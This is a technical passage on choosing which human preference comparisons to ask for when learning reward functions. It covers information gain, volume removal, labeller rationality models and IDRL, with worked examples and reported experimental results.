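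A simpler rule is to ask about the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. This rule can't distinguish pair 1 from pair 3. It also ranks pair 1 above pair 4, although a label for pair 4 gives some information about the reward and a label for pair 1 gives none.

Houlsby and colleagues explain that the simpler rule is safe when every question has the same amount of noise, because the average entropy is then the same for all of them and leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The noise can be equal when a program is learning to predict a measured quantity, but in human comparisons it depends on how close the two options are. Rules that don't account for this tend to select the same close comparisons repeatedly.

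### Volume removal

An influential method for teaching robots had the same flaw. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose the question expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. In simulated driving, their method learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

The idea is easiest to see with a labeller who never errs. Each answer then rules out every reward function that predicted the opposite, and the best question rules out half of them whatever the answer. With a fallible labeller, an answer only reduces the weight of each reward function, by multiplying it by the probability that function gave to the answer. The volume removed is the total weight lost before the program rescales the weights to sum to one. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the expected loss for a pair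 is

$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p) + (1 - \bar p)\,\bar p = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

This depends only on the average prediction and is largest when that prediction is 0.5. So for pairs, volume removal ranks questions exactly as the simpler rule does.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that a question can maximize the expected volume removed and still teach the program nothing. If the program compares a trajectory with itself, every reward function gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the expected volume removed is as large as it can be. But either answer halves all the weights alike, and rescaling restores them exactly.

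Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually stops at a local optimum, and these were often more informative than the global optimum. Even so, many of the questions were hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Splitting the range in half means asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, and few people could tell them apart.

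### Did information gain make the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with the two-term formula, which gives a trajectory compared with itself the lowest possible score, zero. The formula takes about as long to compute as volume removal, because both methods use the same posterior samples.

The researchers compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a road, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and Fetch, a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. Each method chose from 500,000 random pairs, and they repeated each test with 100 random reward functions. Information gain recovered the true reward weights faster in all four tasks.

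Some runs gave the simulated labellers a third option, "about equal". In the model for these runs, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B) - \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the labeller can reliably notice. The probability of choosing B has the same form with A and B swapped, and "about equal" takes up the rest. With $\delta = 1$, the value in these tests, a labeller says "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3.

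The next table shows how many answers of each kind a simulated labeller gave on average. An answer is wrong if the labeller chose the trajectory with the lower reward.

| Task | Wrong, two options: volume removal | Wrong, two options: information gain | Wrong, three options: volume removal | Wrong, three options: information gain | "About equal": volume removal | "About equal": information gain |
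|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Fetch | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

With two options, information gain cut wrong answers by 31% to 53% compared with volume removal. But Bıyık and colleagues also tried random pairs, which led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects. This is a good reason to drop volume removal, but it doesn't show that information gain finds especially easy questions.

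The "about equal" answers were useful because each is evidence against any reward function that gives the two trajectories very different rewards. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the work, compared a program that learned from these answers with one that discarded them. Discarding them slowed learning in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the control problem.

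Real people also found the questions easier. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a physical Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

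Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, significantly so for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, participants in the simulated settings watched one behaviour optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one whose reward was learned from information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

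These participants had to pick one of the two trajectories, so the counts of "about equal" answers come only from simulated labellers. The study also didn't include random pairs, so we don't know how much easier the questions were than randomly chosen ones.

Bıyık and colleagues cite later research which found that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Someone who keeps getting questions with obvious answers may conclude that the robot has learned very little.

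### When to stop asking

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets the minimum number of bits each question must provide to be worth asking, and the program stops when every question's information gain is below its minimum.

For pair 3 in the earlier table, the first answer moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 95–5, after which asking the same question again has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits. If the program asks only questions with an expected gain above 0.2 bits, and no other question meets that threshold, it stops after one answer.

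Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal among lists of questions fixed in advance, but a program that reacts to the answers can sometimes do better. In the example, the second answer has a 9.5% chance of contradicting the first, which would return the probabilities to 50–50 and make a third question worth 0.71 bits. A program that asks the second question, and asks a third only after a contradiction, gains about 0.015 bits on average after costs. The improvement is tiny here, but it shows that a surprising answer can raise the value of another question.

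The same complication affects choosing one question at a time. Programs look only one step ahead because finding the best whole sequence is computationally infeasible in general. The 2019 paper said that this approach was guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. The 2020 paper acknowledges that information gain lacks the mathematical property such a guarantee needs when later questions depend on earlier answers.

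### Batches and more flexible rewards

Choosing questions one at a time also makes people wait. In a separate study in the 2020 paper, a program using volume removal took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* addresses this by selecting several questions at once. The program updates its posterior once per batch, and several people can answer in parallel. Batch selection also suits language models, since vendors already deliver human comparisons in batches.

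The drawback of batching is that no question can be chosen using the answers to others in the same batch. Taking the highest-scoring pairs works badly because they are often near-copies of each other. For example, asking about pair 3 twice yields 0.88 bits in total, not the 1.43 bits obtained by adding the two separate scores. Finding the best batch would mean considering every combination of questions and answers, which is infeasible. The method instead uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes a set less likely the more its members resemble each other. Weighting it by information gain favours batches that are both informative and diverse.

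Most of these robot experiments assume that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, which can severely limit the rewards they can represent. In a version of mini-golf with eight targets, for example, the natural features are the speed and angle of the shot, but no weighted sum of the two can give each target an arbitrary value. Bıyık and colleagues therefore applied the two-term formula to a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates the reward of every trajectory and how uncertain each estimate is.

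For Gaussian processes, Houlsby and colleagues had found a close approximation that needs no samples. Let $\mu$ be the estimated gap in reward between two trajectories and $s$ the standard deviation of that estimate, in units where the labeller's own noise has a standard deviation of 1. The information gain is then approximately

$$h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(s^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04$$

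where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. If the estimated gap is zero, the gain is 0 bits when $s = 0$, 0.28 when $s = 1$ and 0.67 when $s = 3$. The average prediction is 0.5 in all three cases, and only the uncertainty about the reward differs.

### When the labeller model is wrong

The average-entropy term depends on how reliable the program assumes the labeller to be. Many researchers express this with a rationality coefficient $\beta$:

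$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big)$$

A labeller with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost never makes a mistake. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets $\beta$ to 1.

A wrong value of $\beta$ distorts both the choice of question and the interpretation of the answer. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one scores the first clip in a pair 0.3 points above the second while the other scores it 0.3 points below. If the true $\beta$ is 1, the labeller picks the better clip 57% of the time, and the answer gives 0.016 bits of information about which function is correct. A program that assumes $\beta = 10$ calculates that the labeller will pick the better clip 95% of the time and that the answer will give 0.72 bits, about 45 times too many. It will therefore tend to choose pairs that people can barely judge. After a single answer,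 it will also assign 95% probability to one reward function, when the correct probability is 57%.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating people's reliability does much more harm than underestimating it. They show mathematically that if a labeller never errs, the true reward function fits the answers as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the program assumes. If the labeller does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. For two options whose rewards differ by one point, that probability is 27% when $\beta = 1$ and 0.7% when $\beta = 5$. A program that overestimates a labeller's reliability can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

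Ghosal and colleagues also tested a way to measure $\beta$. They told the labeller to answer as if a known reward were their own, then fitted $\beta$ to the answers. In simulated grid worlds, 20 of these answers gave results close to those obtained with the true $\beta$. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases in demonstrations, such as short-sightedness, but not with over-optimism.

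In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because the participants answered those almost perfectly. In the tests that used only comparisons, the pairs were random. The program chose its questions only in tests where it could also choose the kind of feedback. So there is good evidence that a wrong $\beta$ distorts the interpretation of comparisons, but these experiments didn't measure how much it worsens the choice of which comparisons to show.

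A program can also learn the labeller's noise level along with the reward. For such cases, Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the two-term formula that counts only information about the parameters of interest. It is slower, because each possible noise level needs its own set of reward samples. Bıyık and colleagues used a simpler method when they let $\delta$ vary between simulated labellers, scoring information about the reward and $\delta$ together. The program may then use some questions to learn about the labeller, but offering the "about equal" option still worked better than forcing a choice. Another approach is to learn directly from people's answers which pairs they can judge.

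### Modelling what people pay attention to

A single noise level can't describe a labeller who judges one aspect of a behaviour carefully and overlooks another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that first learn from demonstrations and then ask for comparisons.

Starting with demonstrations usually reduces the number of comparisons needed. In the 2020 simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, a program learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it did from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But demonstrations can also mislead. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pay little attention to how close it passes to another person. The robot then starts with a wrong estimate of how much that distance matters, and has to use its early questions to correct it.

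Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups, using statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. They then edit the robot's beliefs before it asks anything:

- For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and starts from complete uncertainty.
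- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot chooses its questions with the same information-gain formula as before. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the highest-scoring questions are mostly about them.

Each question can also come with an explanation that tells the person which features to focus on. To interpret the answers, Merker and colleagues give every feature its own rationality coefficient:

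$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l} \beta_l\, w_l\, \big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of feature $l$ in trajectory A, $w_l$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention the person pays to it. The robot assumes equal attention to every feature when there is no explanation, but when there is one, it sets $\beta_l$ to zero for every feature the explanation leaves out.

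Suppose trajectory A scores 2 points higher than trajectory B for staying further from a person, and 3 points lower for passing closer to a laptop. With $\beta_l = 1$ for both features, a labeller who considers both prefers A 27% of the time, while one who considers only the distance to the person prefers it 88% of the time. Xing's attention factor multiplies the whole reward gap, so it can make an answer noisier but can't reverse the likely choice. When attention varies by feature, the likely choice can reverse, and a robot that misjudges which features the labeller considered may learn the opposite of what the labeller meant.

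In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, editing the beliefs improved the true reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by 13.0% over the usual method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Merker and colleagues also tried leaving the beliefs unedited and scoring questions only by what they would reveal about the neglected features. That worked less well, presumably because the robot was still estimating the score from misleading beliefs.

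The explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the demonstrations neglected only one feature, the results improved at first and then got worse as the robot asked more questions. The robot learned about the neglected feature from the answers, but not how to weigh it against the others.

In a study of the coffee task, twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under every condition. Both the edited beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One said they liked balancing the features themselves.

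The researchers told participants what the robot's goals were and gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study shows what the method can do when the grouping is right. In the simulations, the robot had to group the features itself and sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded good information and needed extra questions to recover it.

### Information that changes no decision

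The main objection to all these methods is that they give equal weight to every part of the reward, including parts that no good policy ever encounters. For example, a robot might have to fetch either an apple or a pear without knowing which is worth a point more. It also doesn't know whether falling down the stairs is worth −10 or −20, but it knows that dropping a tray of glasses is worth −15.

Comparing the apple with the pear has an information gain of 0.16 bits. Comparing the fall with the dropped tray has a gain of 0.94 bits, because their rewards differ by five points in an unknown direction and the labeller will almost certainly answer correctly. Choosing by information gain therefore means asking about the fall. No sensible policy falls down the stairs, so the answer can't affect what the robot should do. Asking about the fruit would help, despite the lower information gain. Without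 an answer, the robot fetches the worse fruit half the time and loses 0.5 points on average, but one answer reduces the average loss to 0.27.

Houlsby and colleagues describe such methods as "agnostic to the decision task at hand" and give practical reasons to accept this. The designer may not know in advance which decisions the model will inform, or may want it to do well on many. Estimating how every possible answer would affect a decision can also take far more computation. In their classification experiments, BALD compared well with methods that made these estimates, even though those methods had more information.

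The objection also matters less when the reward has only a few features. The weight on a car's speed affects almost every trajectory, so learning it usually helps. That may help explain the good results in the robot experiments. A flexible reward model can assign separate values to thousands of situations, so information about those values is more likely to be useless.

The simulations by Bıyık and colleagues couldn't have revealed the problem, because they measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. That test treats all the weights alike, as information gain does. Their participants' preference for the final behaviour and the true reward of the trajectories that Merker and colleagues' robot ranked highest are better evidence. But neither study compared information about the whole reward with information about which policy is better. In the fruit example, ranking questions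 by the second kind of information would put the fruit question first, because the answer about the fall provides none of it.

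## Choosing comparisons by information gained about the difference between policies

Lindner and colleagues designed Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) to avoid questions whose answers can't change what the robot does. It scores each query by how much the answer would reveal about the difference in return between two policies that could each be the best. The reward model only has to be accurate enough to show which of those policies is better.

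### The procedure

The program needs a belief about the reward, a learning algorithm that can train a policy on any given reward, and a set of queries it could put to the labeller. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy on each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query with the highest information gain about that difference.
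4. Update the posterior with the answer.

With $\Pi_c$ for the set of candidates, steps 2 and 3 are

$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big)$$

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\; y \mid q\big)$$

where both formulas use the posterior after all the answers so far. When the labelling budget runs out, the program averages the reward functions in the posterior and trains a final policy on the average. Averaging does no harm here. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best under the average reward also has the highest expected return.

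Step 1 uses Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. Each draw selects a policy with probability equal to its current chance of being the best. A policy with a 10% chance will be missing from a set of five candidates 59% of the time, but the chance that it never appears in ten rounds is only 0.5%. Policies that the answers have ruled out stop appearing, so the labeller spends no more time on them.

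*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method that draws two policies in this way, runs each once, and asks which trajectory is better. IDRL adds a search for the best query. That query may compare two clips that neither candidate policy produced, or ask for a rating of a single state.

### The Gaussian case

The formulas become simple when the belief about the rewards is Gaussian, as it is with a Gaussian process. Let $\mu$ hold the expected reward of every state and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances, and let $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$ be the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. The difference in return is then also Gaussian, with

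$$\text{mean} = v^{\top}\mu, \qquad \text{variance} = v^{\top}\Sigma\, v$$

A state that both policies visit equally often has $v = 0$ and drops out of the calculation.

The entropy of a Gaussian is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \cdot \text{variance})$, which rises with the variance. Step 2 therefore picks the pair of candidates whose difference has the largest variance.

For step 3, let the answer be a noisy reading of some weighted sum of rewards, $y = c^{\top} r + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. A comparison of two states has a weight of 1 on the first state, −1 on the second and 0 on all the others. By the standard rule for updating Gaussian beliefs, the variance that remains after the answer is

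$$v^{\top}\Sigma\, v \;-\; \frac{(v^{\top}\Sigma\, c)^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2}$$

The information gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variance before the answer to the variance after it. The variance before the answer is the same for every query, so the best query is the one that leaves the least variance. The remaining variance doesn't depend on the labeller's answer, so the program can compute it exactly before asking.

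People who compare two options give a choice instead of a number. For the Gaussian-process version of IDRL, Lindner and colleagues therefore assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the labeller prefers A with probability $(1 + r(A) - r(B))/2$. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the average answer equals the difference in reward, and a single choice is a very noisy measurement of it. The probability of choosing A is then a linear function of the reward difference, instead of the curve used in the Bradley–Terry model. A second version of IDRL, for neural networks, keeps the Bradley–Terry model and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian.

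### Four foods

In the full version of the food-fetching example, Lindner and colleagues let the robot make only four moves through a grid with walls. Two routes could be best. One collects the cherry and the apple, the other collects the cherry and the corn, and neither reaches the pear. Learning the whole reward would take four queries, one for each food. IDRL needs only two, for the apple and the corn, to determine which route is better.

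To apply the same example to comparisons, suppose the beliefs about the four foods are independent Gaussians with the same mean and with variances of 9 for the pear, 4 for the cherry, 1 for the apple and 1 for the corn. Each answer gives the difference in value between two foods, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The cherry cancels out of the difference in return, leaving the apple's value minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2.

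For information about the whole reward, the gain from comparing two foods is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{sum of their variances}}{0.25}\right)$$

Comparing the pear with the cherry gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 53$, or 2.86 bits, but none of this information is about the difference between the policies, because neither value affects that difference. Comparing the cherry with the apple reduces the variance of the difference from 2 to $2 - 1/5.25$, or 1.81, a gain of 0.07 bits. Comparing the apple with the corn reduces it from 2 to $2 - 4/2.25$, or 0.22, a gain of 1.58 bits.

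The last column of the table gives the *regret*, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy the robot ends up with. Before any question, the expected regret is 0.56.

| Foods compared | Bits about the reward | Bits about the difference in return | Expected regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear and cherry | 2.86 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Pear and apple (or corn) | 2.68 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
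| Cherry and apple (or corn) | 2.20 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Apple and corn | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.03 |

The two criteria rank the queries in opposite orders. The query that gives the least information about the reward removes nearly all of the regret, while the query that gives the most removes none.

These gains can exceed one bit because the labeller answers with a number. If the labeller only chose the better food, the approximation by Houlsby and colleagues would put the information gained about the reward at roughly 0.86 bits for the pear and cherry, 0.77 for the cherry and apple, and 0.65 for the apple and corn, the same order as with numerical answers.

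### Why the difference in return

Lindner and colleagues gave two reasons against choosing comparisons by the information they give about which policy is best, although that might seem more natural. The first is practical, since the program would need a probability for every possible policy. Even a grid with 100 states and five actions has about $10^{70}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state.

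The second reason is that the identity of the best policy may not matter. For example, a robot might have to take one food from each of two shelves. The two foods on the first shelf are almost equally good, and the believed difference between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. On the second shelf, one food is probably better, and the believed difference has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. Learning the exact difference on the first shelf would give 1 bit of information about which policy is best and reduce the expected regret by 0.004. Learning it on the second would give only 0.63 bits but reduce the expected regret by 0.25. A program that chose questions to identify the best policy would choose one about the first shelf, while IDRL would choose one about the second, where the difference in return is far more uncertain.

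*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem for programs that learn from an expert's demonstrations. In one state, the program has identified the best action with high confidence, but its estimate of that action's value is still uncertain. Because the expert's policy is partly random, the probability that the expert takes that action is uncertain too. A rule that targets uncertainty about the policy therefore selects this state to ask the expert about, even though the answer won't change the action. It skips another state where the best action is unknown and a mistake could have serious consequences.

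Learning each policy's return separately would not work well either. Suppose the labeller in the four-food example rates single foods, with the same noise. Rating the cherry gives 1.31 bits about the two returns taken together, but none about the difference between them. Rating the apple gives only 0.42 bits about the two returns taken together, but 0.37 bits about their difference.

Research on bandit problems, in which a program tests options with noisy results to find the best one, supports the same choice. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies problems where the options a program can test are not the ones it must choose between, much as queries differ from policies. Its algorithm, RAGE, picks the tests that best reveal differences between the remaining options. RAGE needed far fewer tests than a rival, ALBA, and the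 paper attributes this mainly to ALBA's aim of measuring each option's value well. Lindner and colleagues show that IDRL can be understood as a version of RAGE that adapts to each answer. RAGE guarantees that the gap between the best option and the worst one still under consideration shrinks exponentially, but Lindner and colleagues do not prove an equivalent guarantee for IDRL.

IDRL's choice of policies has a weakness, because step 2 considers only how uncertain a difference is and not how large it probably is. It uses the denominator of policy separation but ignores the numerator. Suppose that, in the two-shelf example, the favourite on the first shelf is now ahead by 6 points with a standard deviation of 3, while the foods on the second shelf have an expected difference of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The first difference is more uncertain, but the favourite is already 98% likely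 to be better, so full knowledge of that shelf would save only 0.03 points, compared with 0.80 for the second.

Thompson sampling mostly prevents this mistake. A sampled reward function ranks the first shelf's underdog above its favourite only 2.3% of the time, so all five candidates take the favourite about 89% of the time. The candidates then don't differ on the first shelf, so the comparison is about the second. With a fixed list of candidates that included poor policies, nothing would prevent the mistake.

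### Small environments and driving

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL only with simulated labellers, which answered according to a true reward hidden from the program. They compared it with choosing queries at random and with choosing them by information gain about the reward. Where possible, they also compared it with three other scores: expected improvement, which is used to find the highest reward, and maximum regret and expected policy divergence, which both take policies into account.

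Two of the environments each isolate one way to waste a query. In Chain, a row of 20 states, both of the agent's actions move it right for the first 10 states, so learning the rewards there can't improve its behaviour. In Junction, the agent chooses one of two paths and then wanders back and forth along it. Every state on the lower path has a reward of 0.8. The rewards on the upper path rise to 0.91 but average only 0.62, so a program that searches for the highest reward will choose the wrong path.

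A third environment was a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, two each of ten types. Each type had a random value between −1 and 1, and the agent had to find the best object it could reach. The simulated labeller gave the reward of a single state in some tests and compared two states in others. Over 30 random runs, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries than the other methods in all three environments.

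However, reward models learned with IDRL usually had a higher squared error, measured over all states, than those learned with the alternatives, because few of IDRL's queries were about states that didn't affect the choice of policy.

In the driving task, which came from Sadigh and colleagues, a car shares a three-lane road with another car that changes lanes, and the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. The researchers drew 200 reward functions, found a good policy for each, and let the program compare any two of the resulting trajectories, giving 19,900 possible queries. IDRL did best again, but its advantage over choosing queries by information gain about the reward was small, as one would expect with so few reward weights.

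### The corridor tasks

The largest improvements came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move to a goal cell and stop there. One version used Swimmer, a snake-like robot, and the other used Ant, which has four legs. The reward model had 39 features, three for each cell, so knowing how the robot should move in one cell gave no information about how it should move in the next. The simulated labeller gave each clip a numerical rating instead of comparing clips. The clips came from a policy that wandered along the whole corridor.

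The table gives the regret after 20 queries. It also shows what happens when the program updates its candidate policies less often.

| How the program chose queries | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
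| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

With frequent updates, IDRL reduced regret by about 80% to 85% compared with random queries. Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL first selected clips near the starting point, then moved further along the corridor as the policy learned to advance. The other methods spread their 20 queries over the whole corridor.

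These results are good evidence that it matters what the information is about, but the task suits IDRL unusually well because the reward has separate values for every cell. Lindner and colleagues designed this task because the standard running tasks were too easy for a Gaussian process, which can learn from a few examples that faster is better. The labels were also ratings, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be for comparisons, each of which carries less information than a rating.

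IDRL took about 40 hours per run in either corridor, while the simpler methods took two or three. Updating the candidates only once cut IDRL's run time to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant, but lost much of the benefit, especially for Ant.

### Neural networks and 1,400 comparisons

The largest test used comparisons and a neural reward model on eight standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Lindner and colleagues closely followed the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, with 1,400 simulated comparisons of 40-step clips. Training new policies for every query would have been too slow, so they kept three candidate policies and periodically trained them further on newly sampled rewards. To approximate the posterior, they treated the network's last layer as a Bayesian model with a Gaussian belief (a Laplace approximation) and kept the rest of the network fixed.

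A score of 0 is the return of a policy that acts at random, and 100 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. Averaged over the eight tasks, policies learned significantly faster with IDRL than with queries chosen at random or by information gain about the reward. IDRL was clearly better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about equal to the alternatives on Walker2d, which has two legs. On a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, random queries did best.

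Poor settings are unlikely to explain why IDRL was outperformed on HalfCheetah, because the researchers tuned the settings only on that task, including how often IDRL updates its candidates. With five runs per task, chance may explain some of the differences between tasks.

Part of IDRL's average advantage may also come from the clips available to it. IDRL could draw clips from its candidate policies as well as from the main policy, while the other methods had only the main policy's clips. Without the extra clips, IDRL usually did worse, but it did better on the standard Swimmer task. The researchers suspect that much of the variation between tasks depends on which queries the program has to choose from.

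Each candidate trained for as long as the main policy, so IDRL trained four policies where the other methods trained one. It took about 80 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the price of labels. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, a person could label all 1,400 comparisons in one to two hours, and 60 extra hours of computing may cost more than the labels it saves. If each comparison takes an expert several minutes, the labels saved may cost more than the computing.

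In some cases the choice of queries may hardly affect the final policy, because better queries can't help much once the reward model is good enough to train that policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports tests in which policies learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, using reward models trained on a limited number of comparisons. Averaged over all tasks, the final policies performed similarly under every active method, and they matched or fell slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

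### Candidates that leave out the best policy

IDRL's argument assumes that at least one candidate policy is close to the best. If all the candidates share a mistake, the mistake cancels out of every difference between them, so no query about it scores well.

Suppose the grid with the four foods also has a third route, which collects the cherry and the pear, but the learning algorithm never finds it. The pear then appears irrelevant, although its value is the most uncertain of the four. A robot that learned the exact values of the apple and the corn would still lose about 1 point on average compared with one that knew all the values and all the routes. That is more than the 0.56 points at stake in the choice between the apple and the corn.

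The set of candidates may be incomplete because the learning algorithm is too weak to find good policies or because the program draws too few samples. Rare updates can also leave it incomplete, because the old candidates reflect beliefs that later answers have changed. This probably explains why regret in the Ant corridor rose from 2.2 to 12 when the program updated the candidates only once.

The posterior may also be overconfident. The sampled reward functions will then be nearly identical and produce nearly identical policies, so the program's calculations will show little remaining uncertainty, just as they would if it had found the best policy.

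### When trying out policies is expensive

Lindner and colleagues assume that the program can freely run policies in the environment, which it must do to train the candidates and measure how often they visit each state. The assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but a hospital cannot try out five candidate treatment policies on its patients to choose a question for a doctor.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to such cases. Its method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from records of past behaviour. Following IDRL, it trains one candidate policy for each reward function in an ensemble. It runs the candidates inside the learned model and asks labellers to compare the two trajectories, from different candidates, on which the ensemble's predicted preferences disagree most. The method penalises policies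 that enter situations the records rarely cover, because the learned model is unreliable there.

The measure was the number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the alternatives selected pairs from the recorded trajectories, and the last could run policies in the real environment.

| Environment | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Access to the real environment |
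|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small abstract problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of sepsis (simulated) | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Pace and colleagues conclude that focusing on plausible policies works better than seeking information about the reward. The results fit that conclusion but don't isolate the effect of this focus, since Sim-OPRL could also generate new trajectories while the other methods had to use recorded ones. The last two columns show how many more comparisons the program needed without access. In the sepsis simulation, it needed three times as many.

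The theory explains why a poor environment model requires so many more comparisons. If the target is a regret of at most $\epsilon$, and errors in the environment model account for $\epsilon_T$ of it, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. When model errors account for half of the allowed regret, the labeller has to answer four times as many comparisons as with an error-free model.

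Where trials are possible but costly, a program can learn about the environment and the reward together. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, draw two complete hypotheses in each round, each with its own reward function and its own account of how the environment works. They train a policy for each hypothesis, run both policies once and ask the labeller which trajectory is better. Unlike IDRL, the method has a proven limit on its expected regret. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per trajectory and $K$ comparisons, the limit grows roughly in proportion to

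$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound on regret. The guarantee is weak in practice unless good comparisons already exist. With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the worst possible regret of 20 only after about a million comparisons. In experiments on two small control problems, the method did better than earlier ones with far fewer comparisons.

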